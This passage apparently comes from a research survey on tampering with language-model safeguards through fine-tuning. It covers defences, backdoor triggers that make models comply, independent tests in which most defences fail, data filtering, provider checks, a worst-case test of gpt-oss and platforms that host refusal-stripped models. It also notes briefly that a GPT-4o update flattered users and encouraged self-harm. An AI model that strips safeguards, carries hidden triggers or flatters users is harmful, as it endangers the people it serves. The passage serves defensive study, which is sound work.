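where $R_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. At the start, $R_t$ is 1 and so is $w_t$, which means that training begins normally. Suppose fine-tuning has since made a token 100 times more likely. With $\beta_t=2$, its weight falls to 0.0002, and further training on that token almost stops. With $\beta_t=0.1$, the weight is still 0.77. Qi and colleagues used strong restraint on the first five tokens and weak restraint after that, so the model could learn new content while its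 choice of opening stayed close to the original.

The loss also helped when Qi and colleagues trained models to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a trigger was present. After standard fine-tuning, 90.9% of triggered requests succeeded on Llama 2 and 82.3% on Gemma. With the new loss, which did not require the provider to know the trigger, the rates were 10.9% and 1.9%.

Constraining the opening tokens had little effect on task scores in most cases. Llama 2 reached 37.4% accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics with it, compared with 41.7% after standard training. In the other five comparisons, the scores were within 1.6 points of the standard ones or slightly higher. But the constraint can't be expected to stop harm that doesn't depend on how a reply begins, such as writing insecure code.

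RefusalGuard protects the model's internal structure instead of its words. Asif and Amiri first find the directions associated with refusal in the original model's activations. They then freeze all the original weights and add small trainable modules that edit the activations at certain layers. For each edit, the software separates the part that lies along the refusal directions from the rest and penalises only that part. The full loss is

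$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|P(\tilde h - h)\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is an activation before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the activation after it, and $P$ keeps only the part along the refusal directions. The average runs over the training examples and edited tokens, and the software adds up the results for the different layers. If an edit moves an activation by 3 units along the refusal directions and 4 units at right angles to them, the penalty is 9, and the 4 units cost nothing. The model can therefore learn a new task as long as the task doesn't require movement along the refusal directions.

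RefusalGuard kept the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B to 2% or less. On the same tests, two other methods that work on activations did less well, with rates of 21.5–27.0% for circuit breakers and 10.5–14.5% for RepBend. But RefusalGuard also reduced the models' abilities more. Accuracy on mathematics was 67.0% on Llama, compared with 76.0% after ordinary LoRA training, and 60.4% on Gemma, compared with 70.5%. Scores on two other tests fell by six or seven points. Many customers would notice the loss, though Asif and Amiri call it modest.

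The paper's measures of harm also give conflicting results. On AdvBench, fewer than 1% of attacks on the protected Llama model counted as successful, yet about 21% of its replies appear to have received the most harmful grade on a separate 1-to-5 scale. That is still far below the 67% for ordinary LoRA training, but the protection looks much weaker on this scale than it does by attack success rate.

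Providers can also give suspicious training examples less weight in the loss. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a method that does this by estimating how likely each example is to be safe. This avoids having to either keep or drop each doubtful example, but it depends on the same kind of judgement as a filter and can make the same mistakes.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

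Repair methods take the fine-tuned model as it is and alter its weights. *GradShield* (2026) describes three ways to do this: merging, projecting and masking. In its simplest form, merging mixes the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

Setting $s=1$ leaves the customer's model unchanged, and $s=0$ restores the original model. Values in between remove some of what the model learned and restore some of its old refusals. Projecting keeps only the part of the weight change that lies in certain directions, and masking alters only selected weights.

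Antidote, a method that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes, selects weights by how much they contribute to harmful behaviour. It gives each weight an importance score and then prunes the harmful ones, which means setting them to zero. There are several ways to calculate such scores. A simple one estimates the effect of deleting a weight $w_i$ on the harmful loss:

$$\Delta L_h \approx -\,w_i\,\frac{\partial L_h}{\partial w_i}.$$

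If a weight is 0.5 and its derivative is −0.2, deleting it raises the harmful loss by about 0.1, so harmful answers become less likely. The software would rank all the weights by this estimated increase and delete those with the largest.

The provider can do this without knowing what was in the customer's data, and it takes much less compute than repeating the safety training. The survey reports that Antidote restores safety with minimal loss of usefulness. TamperBench did not test repair methods, so it offers no independent check on that claim. One weight can serve several purposes, so deleting it may reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. Scores based on plainly worded harmful requests might also miss weights that matter only when a trigger is present.

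A little more safety training may be enough to repair accidental damage, as Guo's team found with ten safety examples. Retraining a badly damaged model can make it refuse too many harmless requests, as happened with the Llama version that had lost its refusals.

### How defences did in independent tests

Hossain and colleagues tested defences in two ways, both using TamperBench to search for the most damaging settings that kept the model's loss of ability within a limit. The first test used five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' inventors had published. A version trained with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, held up somewhat better after harmless fine-tuning, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.26 against 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85.

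The published TAR model reduced the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of the lost accuracy came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

The team then applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability.

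| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| TAR | Average cut from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no effect on the other two models |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average still at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |

An accuracy of 7–9% is slightly worse than guessing, so CTRL and T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, had made the Llama models nearly useless before the attacks began. The attacks still removed most of the models' refusals.

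Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with much less training and mostly harmless data. They searched for the best settings for Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then let the attacker search again for its best settings. The tuned Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The tuned TAR version cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, models protected by any version of either defence still scored at least 0.82.

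The weak attack is closer to what a fine-tuning service faces, since the provider controls how long training lasts and can filter out most openly harmful examples. The result on Qwen3-8B suggests that Booster could usefully supplement those measures, but it gives little reason to rely on Booster in an open-weight model.

*A Few Steps Further* tested what happens when an attacker keeps training. It applied six defences to four models and ran the same attack at three strengths, for 72 runs. Every model ended up more harmful than at release, and StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average. Comparing defended with undefended models better shows how much harm the defences prevented. On Llama 3.1 8B, under the strongest attack, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

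One exception was VAA, a defence that concentrates on the safety examples the model currently handles worst, which kept the score low on the Zephyr model throughout. In several other runs, the model became harmful only while losing general ability.

### Why inventors' own tests look better

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method robust to the tests the paper considered. TAR did much worse in later tests, which is common for new defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best ones lasted several hundred steps.

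Researchers who invent a defence usually know which attack they will test it against, and they can adjust the defence until it works. A real attacker can instead adjust the attack after the defence is final. Huang and colleagues require that the harmful examples used to build a defence differ from those used to test it, which prevents the most obvious form of this problem. But the two sets can still be similar, and the length and type of training often stay the same.

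Many tests also use a mild attack. Researchers have often tested their defences against LoRA fine-tuning, which limits how the weights can change, but the PATCHER experiments suggest that earlier defences fail when an attacker trains all the weights. A test that stops after a fixed number of steps can't show whether a defence blocks an attack or only delays it. *A Few Steps Further* recommends measuring harm and ability repeatedly as training continues. If doubling the length of the attack makes it much more successful, the original test was too short.

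The papers are also hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues found that those on TAR, Vaccine, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training each used a different set of tests for safety and ability. *A Few Steps Further* notes that ordinary changes, such as a new random seed or different training software, had overturned the original conclusions about TAR and another defence, RepNoise.

Independent testers can also treat a defence unfairly by using settings that its inventors chose for another model, as Hossain and colleagues did in their main comparison. Tuning the settings improved results against the weak attack and usually reduced the model's loss of ability. But tuning made no real difference against the strong attack, so poor settings do not explain the main result.

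### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The model may then be unable to give useful help even if someone removes its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering biology text out of pre-training data. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about related but harmless biology, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge.

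Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the milder version, a small classifier then read some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.4% of the pre-training set.

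The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. On the harder form of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models relearned the material slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid the effect of circuit breakers.

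O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be a bigger obstacle, since the harmless WMDP datasets and tests alone cost over $200,000 to make. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that missing knowledge does not explain the slow relearning and cannot guarantee it.

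Filters also remove a lot of harmless data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the documents it was meant to remove, but only 44% of the documents it removed were real targets. It discarded over 8% of the training data, so more than 4% was mistakenly discarded. One remedy is to filter individual tokens, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. According to *DETER* (2026), token-level filtering gives a better trade-off between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest, and the advantage grows with model size.

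*Beyond Data Filtering* explores confining dangerous knowledge to a chosen set of weights during training and then deleting those weights. Some of what the model learns from mislabelled documents ends up in the same weights, so labelling mistakes do less damage than they would with a filter. *DETER* periodically uses unwanted text to train the model to suppress the knowledge in it, so that this knowledge will be harder to learn later.

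Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Filtering also does not teach a model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no instruction training, and the tests measured their knowledge rather than whether they would refuse a request. In another set of models, whose developers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can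 remove, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests requires no specialised knowledge and can develop from almost any data.

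## Access rules, release decisions and public policy

No training method has reliably protected a model's refusals from someone who can retrain it freely, so it matters who can retrain a model and who controls the result. A company that hosts a model keeps that control unless it also publishes the weights.

### Checks at fine-tuning services

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on each fine-tuning job for OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which Microsoft offers through its own cloud. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful in the same four categories.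 Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for the training if a job fails either check.

Both checks run in a private workspace for that customer, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This partly addresses the privacy objection to inspecting uploads, but it leaves investigators little to examine if the model later behaves badly.

OpenAI tests finished models in 13 categories, including illegal advice, threats, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many of a model's answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Chen's team worked with conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, so the company also screens training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer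 complains that the company rejected a harmless file as unsafe without explaining why. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that complaint, but an honest customer who gets a false alarm has little information about what triggered it.

OpenAI's category for illegal advice covers help with fraud or hacking, but Microsoft's four categories don't obviously do so. Neither company's documentation gives the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much loss of safety each company accepts. Some attacks will also get through, as they did in the audits by Egler and colleagues.

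A host can still act after a model is deployed. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and it currently has no way to reverse a block on a single end user. However, it describes these measures for GPT-5 and later models, and the GPT-4.1 models that customers can fine-tune are older. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but gives much less detail about how it monitors them in use.

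All of this depends on the host keeping the weights. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models they fine-tune for its serverless service, where Microsoft runs the hardware, so customers can't run those models elsewhere without the filters.

Other companies differed mainly in which models they let customers fine-tune. In a late 2025 comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. Google offered it for several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable at the time. The institute credited both companies with safety measures but didn't describe them.

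### OpenAI's timetable for ending self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026, it told developers that organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From 2 July, it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

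OpenAI gives no reason for the closure and does not connect it with safety.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the three models it lists for supervised fine-tuning, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes either one on the last possible day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

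The closure removes the route that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, but its effect on overall risk is less clear. Some customers may move to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any outside check. Fewer of OpenAI's own models would then lose their refusals, but the total number of weakened models might not fall.

### Why an open release cannot be undone

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still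 work, and their owners could share them.

Corrections to open-weight models also spread slowly. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, but when a developer publishes a better version of an open-weight model, each person running the old one has to decide to replace it, and an attacker has no reason to.

The damage from tampering can spread much faster because only one person has to fine-tune the model, and anyone can then download the altered version without knowing how to fine-tune. The largest open-weight models are a partial exception because they need expensive hardware, which limits direct use to people with money or access to a data centre.

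A developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo that release. This is a reason to wait when the evidence about a model's dangers is poor and likely to improve. The drawback is that researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, which shows little about what an attacker could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI altered the model as an attacker might and tested the result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

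The team made one version that complied with harmful requests and others trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They kept them all private. They wanted to know whether any version reached what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

The refusals were easy to remove, and the model kept its general ability even as its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored higher than human experts. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed that a modified version could score this high.

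Wallace and colleagues compared the altered models with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Clearly better on one test, with little or no lead on the others |
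| Biology, tests by SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

The extra cybersecurity training had very little effect. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. In exercises that simulated an attack on a computer network, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

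OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

The study is good evidence that gpt-oss added little to what people could already get from other open models. Wallace and colleagues did not remove the other models' refusals or give them the same tools, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But their estimate of the worst case could be too low. They list small training sets and simple tools among the study's limits, and say that further pre-training might have added dangerous knowledge.

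The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because equal scores on a biology test don't mean equal risk. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a skilled attacker might get out of it. A real attacker would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI can withdraw o3, which it plans to do on 11 December 2026.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what is already available. Suppose each of ten new models scores three points higher than the best open model before it. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the best score by 30 points, so a developer also needs to consider the absolute level of danger.

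Open models have become much more capable since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The 2025 finding about gpt-oss is weak evidence about models like these, which need their own tests.

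Few developers publish tests of deliberately altered versions of their models. Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and read the technical report for each one's most popular 2025 release. Only OpenAI's report covered tests of a deliberately altered model. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance or releasing the model in stages. Developers may have taken these steps without reporting them, but regulators and users can't tell. Results from ordinary capability tests can also be missing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes that the developer of GLM-5.2 reported no results of its own on cybersecurity benchmarks.

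### Proposals for managing open-weight models

Casper and colleagues want developers to routinely test models after tampering, and to release them in stages so that problems can emerge while the developer still has control. They list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of which concern the stages between closed and open release. For example, a developer could put part of a model on users' devices and keep the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down because the two parts must constantly exchange data, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part.

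Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, used a simpler kind of staged release in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company first limited the model to selected security partners in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with such partners. OpenAI and Anthropic still require registration for their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws. Two weeks gives partners some time to find and fix flaws in important software, but the developer loses control of the model once it publishes the weights.

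Z.ai also helped to write one of the most detailed proposals, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Tse, Galeev and colleagues start from an existing framework for advanced models and examine which of its measures need a developer who can restrict access to the model, monitor its use or withdraw it. They then look for replacements that still work after release. The proposal covers risk identification, thresholds, assessment of the model against those thresholds, mitigation and governance. It applies only to open models near the frontier, so that smaller projects don't carry the same burden.

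Tse and colleagues argue for stricter capability thresholds for open models. Suppose, for example, that a host's filters and account bans stop 90% of attempted misuse. If the developer published the same model without those protections, ten times as much misuse would get through. To keep the expected harm the same, the average harm from each successful misuse would have to be a tenth as large. Besides the model's capability, they consider where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope.

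The framework leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. Z.ai, a co-author, has a commercial interest in releasing open models. Its involvement makes it more likely that at least one major developer will follow the framework, though Z.ai's own releases will be better evidence of that than the document.

### Hosting models without safeguards

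Most people get open models through sharing platforms, so a platform's rules affect how widely altered models spread. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Uploaders choose the labels, so the count can miss altered models. It can also include several copies of the same model.

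Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October, the platform removed a model that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently.

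The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply makes a model answer questions. Models without safeguards have a legitimate market. The German news site heise online (2026) describes a start-up that sells them, and notes that they help security teams but also create new risks of misuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed.

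Takedowns would do little against skilled attackers, since TamperBench found that fine-tuning weakened the refusals of every model it covered. They would do more against people who can run a model but not alter one. A rule based on how uploaders advertise their models is easy to enforce, but uploaders can easily avoid it by changing the description. A rule based on behaviour would require the platform to test thousands of models, including harmless ones whose refusals weakened by accident.

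Better tools for tracing models would help. Casper and colleagues describe methods for inferring from a model's weights which model it came from, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also build a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights, though ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make current watermarks undetectable.

### Arguments for openness and for restrictions

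Safety research depends heavily on open weights. All 21 models in TamperBench were open, and outsiders could not have run the same experiments on a closed model. Researchers who study refusal directions or compare activations before and after fine-tuning also need the weights. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can use open models to check developers' claims.

Running a model without depending on its developer has other benefits. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a community can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Security teams can use a model on their own systems during an attack. Open models also let smaller firms compete without paying to train a model from scratch, and spread control over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

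Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made the economic argument in an open letter in July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. Wright (2026) notes in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Huang also argued that a model's flaws are easier to find when more people examine it. That is plausible for flaws a developer can fix in the next version, but finding a flaw doesn't repair copies already in use.

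Commercial interests closely match these positions. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from closed models. Either side could still be right, but these interests are a good reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

The argument for restrictions is strongest for models with dangerous abilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 lacked meaningful safeguards and significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though it could also help defenders. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert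 thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

The absence of known attacks over such a short period is only weak evidence of safety. Someone who runs a model on private hardware leaves no record with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Anthropic's tests measured what the model could do and how easily its safeguards failed, not how often criminals would use it, so their results are compatible with the absence of known attacks.

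The evidence better supports different rules for different models than a general ban or a general exemption. A small model that adds nothing to what is already available offers the benefits of openness at little extra risk, even if anyone can remove its refusals. Before releasing a model near the frontier in biology or cybersecurity, a developer should publish tests like OpenAI's, with the refusals removed and the dangerous abilities trained as far as possible.

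### Legal duties and modified models

Most of these measures are voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say a few jurisdictions are starting to require some practices by law.

It is hard to decide who should carry such duties when a model has been modified. One company may train the model, another may fine-tune it, someone else may merge in an adapter, and a business in another country may offer the result to the public. Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to establish who is accountable for harm. Private agreements solve only part of the problem. A fine-tuning service can enforce its terms by closing a customer's account. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which imposes no safety duties and lets anyone alter and redistribute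 the model as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice.

Lawmakers who want to regulate people who modify models would also have to decide which modifications count. A computing threshold would exempt hobbyists and small businesses, but it would miss most harmful fine-tuning, which takes very little computing. A duty to retest a modified model before offering it to the public would fit the evidence better, because harmless data can weaken refusals too. This duty would bind businesses that want to obey the law, but it would do little about people who modify a model for their own use.
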